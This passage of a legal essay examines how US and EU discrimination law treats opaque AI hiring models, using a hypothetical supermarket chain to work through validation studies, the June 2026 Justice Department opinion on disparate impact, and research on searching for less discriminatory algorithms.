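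Workday's most damaging claim is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had thought that graduation years might serve as a substitute for ages. If Workday is right, the age claim still lacks the kind of short table that settles the supermarket example, more than three years after Mobley sued.

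Workday also says that its opponents report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is thin because it rests on the recollections of a few plaintiffs, but comparing the two groups of employers could be quite informative. An expert with data on applicants' ages and outcomes could test whether older applicants do worse relative to younger ones at employers with the feature on than at employers with it off. The expert would have to adjust for differences in the jobs and the applicants, but neither side would have to explain the model. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

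## Justifying a model that nobody can explain

Once an applicant proves that the supermarket chain's model causes a disparity, the chain must demonstrate that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII has put this burden of persuasion on the employer since 1991.

Congress defined neither phrase and didn't say whether an employer must know why its practice works or only that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody worked out how it relieves pain. The chain could likewise learn that high scorers make good managers without knowing what the score measures, and that finding can be enough under the federal rules on validation.

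### Three kinds of validation

The EEOC and three other agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), now in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection tool has an adverse impact can use any of three kinds of study to defend it.

A criterion study compares people's test scores with a measure of how they later perform, such as sales, errors or a supervisor's rating. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the job. The supermarket could ask applicants to draw up a week's staff rota, for example, because trainee managers do that every week. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters for doing the job well.

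A content study can't validate the chain's neural network, because scoring a CV isn't a sample of a manager's work. A construct study is possible without examining how the model works. The chain could give its trainees an established test of conscientiousness and check whether the model's scores agree with the results. But somebody would first have to name the trait, and the Guidelines warn that this kind of validation takes a long series of studies. A criterion study is the obvious choice because it requires no theory of what the score means.

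Suppose the chain has hired 300 trainees through the model, none of whom the vendor used to train it, and store managers rate each trainee after a year. The correlation between scores and ratings is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The usual test of whether this could be chance is

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.25 × √(298 / 0.9375) ≈ 4.5

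If scores and ratings were unrelated, a correlation this far from zero would turn up about once in 80,000 tries. Under the Department of Labor's copy of the Guidelines, a relationship is generally accepted if chance would produce it no more than one time in twenty. The chain easily meets this standard without anyone having to look inside the network.

A correlation of 0.25 is useful but modest. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 58% of trainees with above-average scores get above-average ratings, compared with 42% of the others. With 300 trainees, even a correlation of 0.12 would pass the significance test, although the scores would account for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. The Guidelines partly address this problem by calling for close review when a large study finds only a weak correlation and the tool has a large adverse impact.

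The Guidelines also prevent an employer from relying on a vendor's reputation, sales literature or list of satisfied customers. The employer can use a study the vendor did elsewhere, but only if the jobs are similar enough. However, they require little information about the model itself. An employer that validates its own procedure must describe it completely, but it need only give the title, form and publisher of a commercially available one. A chain that bought its network could apparently meet this requirement by giving the product's name.

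### What a correlation leaves open

The ratings may be biased. Suppose 100 of the 300 trainees belong to group B, and store managers rate them 0.8 standard deviations below equally good colleagues in group A. The model learned from similar ratings, so it also scores group B 0.8 standard deviations lower. Even if the score predicts nothing within either group, the correlation across all 300 trainees will be about 0.12, which is statistically significant. The bias would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations on both measures to produce the chain's full correlation of 0.25. The chain can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group but not understanding the model.

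In *Albemarle Paper*, the Supreme Court rejected a criterion study that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The Court also objected that the study covered mostly experienced white workers, whereas many job applicants who took the test were younger, inexperienced and not white. Although the justices wanted to understand the measure of performance, they did not ask why people who chose one answer on the test worked better than people who chose another.

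The supermarket also has ratings only for people it hired, nearly all of whom had high scores. Statisticians call this range restriction and have a standard correction for it. If the hires come from the top 26.4% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the hires' scores vary about half as much as all applicants' scores, and the correction raises the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.46. The chain's expert will want to use the higher figure. But the correction assumes that the same relationship holds below the cut-off, and the chain has never seen the work of the 1,472 applicants it rejected, who are the subject of the lawsuit.

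Jobs also change. If the model favours applicants who have handled cash, it may stop working when the shops go cashless. Managers who know that the model uses this feature can anticipate the problem. If they know only the correlation, they will have to wait for another year of ratings to discover it. And if the vendor has retrained the model since the study, the study validated a version that the chain no longer uses.

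Some correlations may hold up statistically and still have no sensible connection to the job. In 2018 the employment lawyer Mark Girouard described a CV-screening tool that a client was thinking of buying. An audit found that the tool treated being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school as the two strongest predictors of performance. The client didn't buy it. This is a single anecdote, but if the audit had been unable to show which predictors the tool used, the client might have seen only a respectable correlation.

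### Whether prediction is enough

Barocas and Selbst worried that employers could justify a biased model through criterion validation, by showing that it predicts well. If the employer chooses an outcome that matters for the job, and the model predicts that outcome, a court will probably accept the model as job-related. This kind of validation suits machine learning well because developers build these models to find correlations with an outcome. In 2017 Pauline Kim objected that the defence can become circular. When a model relies on apparently arbitrary features, the claim that it is job-related may rest only on the correlation, and she wanted courts to ask employers for more.

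Others expect a firm that can't interpret its model to struggle in court. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, comes close to this view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She writes that the law's test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This question uses the language of content and construct validation, and a company can't easily answer it without knowing what its model measures. Yet she also criticises tools "that cannot be shown to predict job performance", and a model that nobody can interpret can meet that standard. She describes an enforcement case, settled in 2021, in which a trucking company had rejected women drivers because of a test that it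 had no evidence was related to the job. A good criterion study would have given the company a defence whether or not anyone could explain the test.

No American court appears to have decided whether an employer can justify an algorithm it can't explain. The closest rulings mostly support Barocas and Selbst's argument. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted a verbal test for police recruits because the scores were related to results in the training academy, without proof that they predicted performance on patrol. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld a transit agency's ban on drivers with certain violent convictions. The agency's experts testified that such people posed a greater risk, and the dismissed driver offered no expert to contradict them. But the same appeals court had earlier required a test's pass mark to reflect the minimum qualifications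 for the job, a standard that is harder to meet for a company whose vendor simply picked a cut-off.

Houston's schools rated teachers with a vendor's proprietary software, whose details were secret. In a 2017 ruling outside discrimination law, a federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that they had been denied a fair procedure because they couldn't check their scores, but rejected their claim that the ratings were irrational. An unexplained score could therefore satisfy a test of mere rationality, though using it against someone who had no way of finding a mistake might still be unfair.

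Criterion validation thus lets a company defend a model without understanding it, if the validation study is good. An explanation becomes more valuable as the study gets weaker. If the applicant's expert says that the ratings are biased or that the job has changed, the company's expert will want to show which features matter and why a manager needs them. At this step the company has to persuade a judge, and its witness may have to admit under cross-examination that the company doesn't know how the model works, even if Kim and Eisler are right that opacity is irrelevant to proving a disparity.

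### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered no in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office agrees with the White House that the EEOC's approach pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It would use disparities only to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that give rise to a strong inference of intent.

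The Office would make three changes to the Title VII test, of which the change to business necessity matters most for opaque models. An employer would have to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". Selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job could create liability.

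The statute partly supports a lower standard, because it leaves "business necessity" undefined and American courts have sometimes read "necessary" to mean merely useful. It gives much less support to the presumption. Congress put the burden of persuasion on the employer, and the presumption would in practice shift it back to the worker. The presumption would also cover whole categories of test, whereas the statute requires the employer to justify its practice "for the position in question". The Office's list of presumptively valid requirements even includes high-school diplomas and aptitude tests, which the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office replies that there were signs of intent in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though the trial court had found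 no discriminatory intent.

The Office also wants courts to require workers to prove, from the complaint onwards, that a specific practice caused the disparity. This closely follows the statute's wording, but the Office leaves out the exception for practices whose elements nobody can separate. That exception may be the provision a worker most needs when challenging a model with thousands of overlapping inputs.

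Finally, the worker would have to prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she would lose. The words "equally effective" are not in this part of the statute, and the Office inserts them in square brackets when it quotes the provision. It takes the standard partly from *Wards Cove*, but Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. The Office's better authority is a 1988 opinion by four justices, which treated cost as relevant to whether an alternative would be equally effective.

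#### Replies and legal force

Burrows and other former EEOC officials answered on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is wording about effects. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts by race. They think the Office wants to let employers use screening tools, including AI, without checking them against the job's requirements.

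The former officials also say the Office offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into decisions based on race. That goes slightly too far, since the city in *Ricci* threw out exam results because of the racial disparity. But the Court held that this was unlawful, so the case also shows that existing law can restrain employers who overreact.

Some of the criticism is less fair. The Office would still let workers use statistics to prove intent, yet Regan Rush, a former Justice Department lawyer, complained that the opinion recognises discrimination only when somebody confesses to it, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Supporters see the change as a return to merit. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the conservative Center for Equal Opportunity welcomes the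 loss of what it calls the main legal weapon for enforcing diversity quotas.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind any court, and private plaintiffs and states can sue as before. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) warns that relying on it is risky for employers. Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already followed the opinion by removing the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, in a rule that NT Lakis, an employment law firm, says took effect on July 31. OPM still requires federal hiring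 procedures to rest on sound job analysis, so the government holds its own tests to a stricter standard than the Office of Legal Counsel thinks Title VII sets for private companies.

The Office expressly did not address age discrimination, so its constitutional argument does not apply to the age claim against Workday. Defendants in race and sex cases will probably cite the opinion for whatever persuasive value it has. Lawyers and scholars told Bloomberg Government they see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

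### Withdrawing the Guidelines

The Office of Legal Counsel also declared the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and complained that typical employers can't understand them. The complaint about cost is reasonable, particularly for small companies, but it doesn't justify excusing employers from showing that a test works.

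The EEOC had planned to rescind its validation guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency treated the rescission as withdrawing an interpretation and did not ask for public comment. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the guidelines remain in its regulations. Rescinding them would not affect how other agencies use their own copies.

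A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation documents and records by race, sex and ethnicity, including records that can now count against an employer if they are missing. The proposal must go through public comment before it can take effect.

Rescission would remove a method of proof that courts have long accepted, but employers would still have to prove business necessity. As the National Law Review article points out, nobody knows whether judges will keep treating the Guidelines' principles as persuasive. This uncertainty may be worst for companies with opaque models, because the Guidelines gave them an official way to justify a score by its correlation with job performance, without explaining the score. Psychologists' professional standards would probably fill much of the gap. Those standards treat the three kinds of validation as evidence about what a score means, and a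 judge who takes that question seriously may expect the company to answer it.

### What an explanation would be worth

Suppose the supermarket faces a $4 million claim. Its lawyers estimate a 60% chance of proving business necessity with the criterion study alone, and a 75% chance if a witness can also explain what the model rewards and why that matters for managers. With these invented figures, an explanation is worth 0.15 × $4 million = $600,000, so the chain could sensibly pay a developer extra for a model that somebody can explain.

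If courts adopted the Office's standard, the vendor could say that the score ranks applicants by their fit with the job description, and the presumption would supply most of the remaining justification. The lawyers might now put the chance of winning at 95% with or without an explanation, so having one would not help in court. It could even hurt the defense, because the worker would have to show that the model has no plausible connection to the job, and the best evidence for that would be a readable rule that gives extra points to people called Jared. A company that cared only about litigation would therefore prefer not to know how the model works.

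The worker would need an explanation more than she does today. To rebut the presumption, she would have to know what the model uses, and she might need access to the model to prove that another works equally well. But she doesn't choose the model or pay the developer, so her need creates no demand for an interpretable one unless a court holds her lack of an explanation against the company.

Employers can't safely rely on the Office's interpretation of the law. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, told Bloomberg Government that many decisions employers make now are unlikely to reach the courts before Trump leaves office. A company that buys a model in 2026 may therefore have to defend it under another administration's enforcement policy and before a judge who still applies the 1991 statute.

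## Less discriminatory alternatives and the incentive to look for them

Even if the supermarket chain proves business necessity, the worker wins at the third step if she demonstrates an "alternative employment practice" that would serve the chain's needs with a smaller disparity, and the chain "refuses to adopt" it. When the challenged practice is an opaque model, the obvious alternative is another model.

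Suppose the vendor could have trained a second network that picks good managers as reliably as the first.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 360 (30%) | 168 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Second model | 336 (28%) | 192 (24%) | 0.86 |

Both models select 528 people, so the chain holds the same number of interviews. The second model passes the four-fifths rule, and its four-point gap is about 2.0 standard errors, compared with 4.5 for the first model. A worker who could show this model to a judge would have a strong case. But the vendor never trained it, and she doesn't have the data or computers to train it herself.

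### Whether an employer can refuse what it doesn't know

The statute doesn't specify whether an employer can refuse an alternative it didn't know about. Its use of the present tense suggests that the refusal can come during the dispute, after the worker has proposed the alternative. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), a case about police promotions, a federal appeals court suggested that workers must demonstrate a workable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. On this reading, the chain could be liable even if it didn't know about the second network when it turned applicants away. But it might also escape liability by switching models as soon as the worker's expert produces an alternative, which could leave the worker without back pay.

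The employment lawyers Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich proposed a narrower rule in 2019. They thought it unfair to penalise an employer for missing a model that nobody could be sure of finding, so under their rule a worker would win only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative. A court could still order the employer to switch models from then on. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) replies that an employer who didn't know of an alternative should be excused only if it had made a reasonable search.

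The choice between these rules could reverse what a company's lawyers advise. Suppose the chain facing the $4 million claim has already proved business necessity. If the worker can win with any model that a reasonable search would have found, the lawyers might put her chances at 30% if the chain has never searched and 5% if it has searched and adopted the best model it found. The search reduces the chain's expected loss by 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million, so the chain should run it before anyone sues.

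If she can win only with a model that the chain considered and rejected, a chain that never searches faces no risk at this step, while one that searches and keeps its original model has created a list of rejected alternatives that her lawyers can request. If that list gives her a 20% chance of winning, searching has added $800,000 to the chain's expected losses, and the chain's lawyers should advise against it. The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring software, since withdrawn, created a similar problem. It warned that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development, but it left open what would happen if the developer had considered none.

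A company that would adopt a less discriminatory model if it found one has less reason to avoid searching. If the chain switches to the second model, the worker may be unable to prove a disparity. A company has the most reason not to search if it expects to keep its model whatever it finds, or doubts that anyone will ever obtain its selection rates.

### Many models with the same accuracy

The incentive to search also depends on whether less discriminatory alternatives exist. Computer scientists have found that many models usually predict about equally well but differ in how they treat individuals, a phenomenon they call model multiplicity. Lawyers and engineers have often assumed instead that one model predicts best, so that any reduction in disparity must reduce accuracy.

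Black and colleagues use an example of ten people to show that equally accurate models can make different mistakes. If the best possible model gets one person wrong, there are ten models with that error rate, each wrong about a different person. With more people and more mistakes, a developer has more ways to distribute the mistakes, and some of those ways favour one group less than others do.

In the supermarket example, the second model drops 24 people from group A and adds 24 from group B. If 10 of the 24 people dropped and 10 of the 24 added would have made good managers, the two models make the same number of mistakes. Switching to the second model then reduces the disparity by more than half without any loss to the chain.

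In practice, "the same accuracy" means within a margin too small to matter to the business. Black and colleagues describe a study by Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, who varied one part of the process for building a criminal risk-assessment tool. They found models within 1% of the original's accuracy whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower.

Developers are unlikely to find such a model by luck. They choose an outcome to predict, then the inputs, then the type of model and its settings, and each choice rules out many models that nobody will test. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that a model picked at random from a set of about equally accurate models was much less fair than the fairest one in the set. Their calculations cover every possible pattern of decisions on a dataset, including some that no normal training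 method would produce, so they probably overstate what a developer could achieve. Still, a developer who looks only at accuracy has no particular reason to end up with one of the fairer models.

### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude from multiplicity that a company should have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory algorithm before using its model. This would move much of the burden of proof on alternatives from the worker at the third step to the employer at the second.

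They argue mainly that a practice is hardly a "necessity" if the company could have met the same need as well in another way, and with a predictive model it almost always could. They also cite older cases, including *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that business necessity requires the absence of any acceptable alternative that would do the job equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed *Lorillard*, and the Supreme Court didn't disapprove of it when it described a separate third step in *Albemarle Paper*. Under the Uniform Guidelines, too, an employer that validates a test should investigate suitable alternatives.

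The traditional objection is that a defendant can't prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues answer that the defendant would have to prove only that it searched reasonably. They add that comparing models is much easier than comparing two sites for a housing development, for example, because each model comes with measurements of accuracy and disparity. Developers already train and compare many candidate models, so they could record the disparity of each one as well. A claimant would have to repeat the work later, with data the defendant doesn't want to give her.

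Under their proposal, a reasonable search would include collecting or inferring applicants' group membership, testing for disparities before and after deployment, trying changes to the model, adopting the better versions, and documenting why the search stopped. A lender might show how it tested different combinations of inputs, and the claimant might reply that it had ignored an easy and obvious experiment. Even if the search was reasonable, the claimant could still win at the third step by producing a better model that the lender had overlooked.

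The practical argument is strong, but the legal one is less secure. In 1991 Congress put alternatives in a separate provision and placed the burden on the complaining party, so it is awkward to interpret business necessity as already including much the same inquiry. The later cases that Black and colleagues cite also involved simpler alternatives. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company banned its drivers from wearing beards, which excluded Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The alternative was a medical exemption, which anyone could have identified without training a model.

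When Black and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms, and they hoped federal agencies would endorse such a duty. The agencies have since moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey's rule for housing and home lending is harsher than Black and colleagues' proposal, because a business that searched well could still fail to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

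### What counts as a better model

Even with full access to the chain's data, the worker's expert can't prove her case just by producing a model with better numbers. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that such a model is almost always available and may have no practical value.

Suppose the expert has the records of past trainees that the vendor used to train its model, and a list of last year's applicants. She writes a rule that approves every past trainee who did well, rejects the rest, and approves the same fraction of each group among last year's applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the past trainees and shows no disparity among the applicants, but it is useless for choosing next year's trainees. A flexible neural network can memorise its training data in much the same way.

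Engineers normally check whether a model has merely memorised past data by testing it on data they kept aside during training. In court there may be no such data, because both sides have seen all of it. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a judge must consider how well a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. For two models of the same type, the measured results are a fair guide. But if the chain uses a simple formula and the worker offers a huge neural network with slightly better results, the judge should suspect that the network has memorised past data.

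The parties will also disagree about how accurate the models are once deployed. The chain never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so any claim that the second model is equally accurate is partly a guess. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's "reasonably debatable" standard for alternatives, the worker would lose nearly every case about a predictive model, because an expert can always find something to debate.

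Two models may look identical during development, and the chain may learn only after a year of real applicants that it chose the worse one. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the chain's past conduct on the data it had when it chose, but using all the data, including the latest, to decide which model it should use from now on. A court could then order the chain to switch without finding that it had done anything wrong earlier, although they admit that some tension remains between the two goals.

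#### Two defences that don't hold up well

A company might say that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. This is true only of extremely accurate models. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of suitable people it selects, minus λ times the share of unsuitable people it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad choice. They prove that an equally useful set of decisions with no disparity exists whenever the original model scores no higher than

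U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who are suitable. Suppose 40% of the supermarket's applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B would make good managers, so 720 applicants are suitable and 1,280 are not. With λ = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.625 × 0.10 ≈ 0.94. If 330 of the 528 people the model selects are suitable, it scores 330/720 − 198/1,280 ≈ 0.30. This is far below the threshold, so the chain can't claim that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof assumes that somebody already knows who is suitable, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can train a model to make the less discriminatory decisions.

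The chain might say that the search is too hard for any computer. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that, with full information about the population, a company can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. So the chain can't dismiss a search as hopeless, and the worker shouldn't win with a model that reduces the disparity only slightly. If she finds a large improvement, that suggests the chain didn't search properly.

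#### What a simple search achieved

Laufer and colleagues then tried a deliberately crude search on two public datasets: Adult, which is used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and a set of German credit records. They made versions of each type of model by retraining it on random resamples of the training data or with different random starting numbers. They took 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and tested it on another. They repeated this 2,000 times.

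On Adult, the search reduced the gap in selection rates by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1.7 points for logistic regression, a standard statistical formula. The reduction was only 0.6 to 1.0 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but those models also became slightly more useful. On the much smaller German dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no reduction was statistically significant. The second supermarket model reduces the gap by five points, more than the search achieved on Adult, so a vendor using only this method might not find that model.

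The experiment also undermines the rule that would hold an employer liable only for models it considered and rejected. With random forests on Adult, the version that looked best during the search was the least discriminatory of the 100 only 30% to 37% of the time. In the other cases, the developer had rejected a less discriminatory model in good faith, and under this rule that rejection could be used as evidence against the employer.

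### Knowing when to stop

A company with a duty to make a reasonable search needs to know how long it must keep looking. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as an optimal-stopping problem, like deciding when to stop viewing flats and rent the best one so far. The developer trains one model after another and should stop once the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

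That expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by how much it would improve on it if it did. The developer knows neither number, but can put a ceiling on both. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance of beating the best is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The improvement can't be larger than the disparity that remains. Suppose the chain's vendor has trained 351 networks and the best has a gap of four points. The formula gives about a 2.5% chance that another network will have a smaller gap, so the expected gain from training one is at most 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 percentage points. If each network costs $500 to train and the chain would pay less than $5,000 to reduce the gap by a point, it can stop and show a judge the calculation. The guarantee needs an extra assumption when the developer has limited test data, because the best model's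 test result is usually partly due to luck.

Hays and colleagues tested the method on data about income, employment and mortgages, using logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. After about 60 models, training another would reduce the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The method is more conservative and usually trained tens of models more than necessary.

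These models cost about $0.00004 each to train, so expense would be no excuse for skipping such a search. Hays and colleagues warn, though, that commercial lenders have much larger datasets, so retraining would cost them more and probably change less. The method also doesn't establish what a one-point reduction is worth, which is what a court would most need to know. And its guarantee covers only the kind of search the developer chose. A vendor could prove that another thousand retrainings would be pointless and still never have tried the model that leaves out career breaks.

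### What an outside expert would need

The worker's expert can't retrain the vendor's network thousands of times, and may not be able to afford to retrain it even once. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose that the expert prove a less discriminatory model exists without building it.

Their method estimates a curve showing the lowest prediction error that a developer could achieve at each level of disparity. The expert traces the curve for small models by training several of them, penalising disparity more heavily in some than in others. She then uses a formula to predict the curve for a model as large as the vendor's. If the vendor's model has a much larger disparity than the predicted curve shows for the same error, the vendor could have reduced disparity without increasing error.

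The formula has seven unknown constants, so she could in principle fit it with only seven small models. She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, the number of parameters in the vendor's model and the amount of data used to train it. This is far less than a copy of the model, so a judge worried about trade secrets might be more willing to order its disclosure. She would also need to know which group each person belongs to. Workday's data reportedly contains no ages, so the plaintiffs suing the company couldn't use this method for their age claim.

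The evidence for the method is still thin. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 invented applicants with 20 characteristics each, and trained models three times at each of 100 different penalties. The predicted curves matched the results well across models of different sizes, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and the tests did not vary the amount of training data. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because it should underestimate how much the vendor could improve. But they also suggest that an expert might choose a curve lying below all her results, which would make the vendor's model look worse and which a defence expert would probably challenge.

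They don't know whether courts would accept proof that a better model exists if the claimant doesn't produce that model. They suggest the method may be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge that the claimant deserves access to the defendant's data and model.

### Whether interpretability helps the search

In each of these searches, the developer trains many versions of a model, measures the accuracy and disparity of each, and picks one. Nobody has to understand how the model works, so a developer can satisfy a duty to search without making its model any easier to explain.

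Understanding a model helps more when a developer searches for alternatives by changing its inputs. Black and colleagues cite a 2021 bulletin in which the Federal Housing Finance Agency described a hypothetical mortgage model with an input that slightly improves its predictions but greatly reduces approvals of Black borrowers. The model without that input would be a less discriminatory alternative. A developer can find such an input by removing each one in turn and retraining the model, which takes 20 tests for a model with 20 inputs.

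Deleting inputs one at a time fails when they overlap, as career breaks and part-time work do in the supermarket's model. Deleting either one alone changes little, so the developer has to test combinations. Testing every pair of 20 inputs takes 190 runs, and testing every combination takes more than a million. With 3,000 inputs, testing the pairs alone takes about 4.5 million runs. Someone who understands that both inputs penalise people who have cared for children would try deleting them together early on. But this is knowledge about the inputs and the applicants, so the developer could use it to improve an opaque model too.

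The clearest advantage of a simple model is that the search for a less discriminatory alternative can sometimes be complete. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun showed how to find the least discriminatory linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as a points table does, while limiting its errors on a given dataset. For a very small table, a computer can try every possibility. With three rules worth zero to five points each and a pass mark from one to 15, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 15 = 3,240 possible tables. A company could tell a judge that it had checked them all and that no equally accurate table had a smaller disparity, whereas a company with a large network can say only that it had good reasons to stop searching.

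The claimant could still propose a different kind of model, or argue that the points table should have used other inputs. But if the judge follows Laufer and colleagues in distrusting complicated alternatives to simple models, the claimant will have a harder time challenging a points table at the third step. That gives developers a reason to prefer interpretable models, though it matters only if courts hold companies responsible for alternatives they could have found.

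These methods all require data on group membership too, which some companies avoid collecting or using because they fear that considering race in the search is itself unlawful. Northside, the warehouse with the points table, could check every possible table in an afternoon if it knew which applicants were women. Harbour has that information and could start looking for a less discriminatory neural network now.

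## Rules that count opacity or missing records against the defendant

In American disparate-impact cases, a gap in the evidence usually hurts the person suing. Some legal rules instead treat the gap as a reason to suspect the company, which may then have to prove that it didn't discriminate.

Such a rule can apply when nobody can understand how the system works, as with the neural network at the Harbour warehouse, or when the company or its vendor could explain the system but refuses to. It can also apply when nobody kept the necessary records, as at Northside, which has a simple points table but never recorded applicants' sex. A developer can address the first problem with a simpler model and the second by handing over documents, but a company without records needs to start keeping them.

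Whether developers build explainable models depends as much on what rebuts the presumption of discrimination as on what triggers it. A company can keep an opaque model if statistics on outcomes are enough to rebut the presumption, but it needs a model that somebody can explain if it has to show how it reached its decisions.

### How the burden moves in Europe

Three EU directives state the same rule on proof in identical words. It appears in Article 8 of Directive 2000/43 (race), Article 10 of Directive 2000/78 (religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work) and Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 (sex at work). If the claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place, the respondent must prove that it did not.

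This rule is more generous to claimants than American law in two respects. First, the claimant must prove her facts on the balance of probabilities, but the inference of discrimination from them need not be probable. *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings* (Ringelheim, 2019) quotes a 2008 ruling in which the Irish Labour Court said that discrimination need not be the most likely explanation, as long as a court could reasonably infer it. Second, the burden of persuasion moves to the employer even in direct discrimination claims, whereas under *McDonnell Douglas* it stays with the worker.

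The claimant still needs more than a protected characteristic and a rejection. According to Ringelheim, Belgian and Irish courts require some fact that connects the two. A woman who knows only that a model scored her 41 out of 100 has no such fact, so her case may depend on whether the court accepts the model's opacity instead.

The respondent's task is easier than the phrase "prove that you did not discriminate" suggests. *Proving discrimination*, a training paper by the Spanish judge Lousada Arochena, explains that the employer has to prove a positive fact, namely an objective reason for its conduct that is unrelated to the protected characteristic. In *Brunnhofer* (2001), an equal pay case, the EU's Court of Justice also let the employer dispute the facts behind the presumption of discrimination. A company with an opaque model can often dispute those facts with outcome data alone, but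 giving an objective reason usually requires some account of which factors raise a score in the model.

### A pay system nobody could follow

The European rule arose from an opaque pay system at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. The company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. Employees saw only their total pay, so no woman could tell which supplement she had not received or why.

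In 1989 the Court ruled that an employer must prove its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Opacity alone did not shift the burden, but it meant the claimant did not have to compare her job with a particular man's. Lousada Arochena points out that this comparison would have been impossible under a system she couldn't see into.

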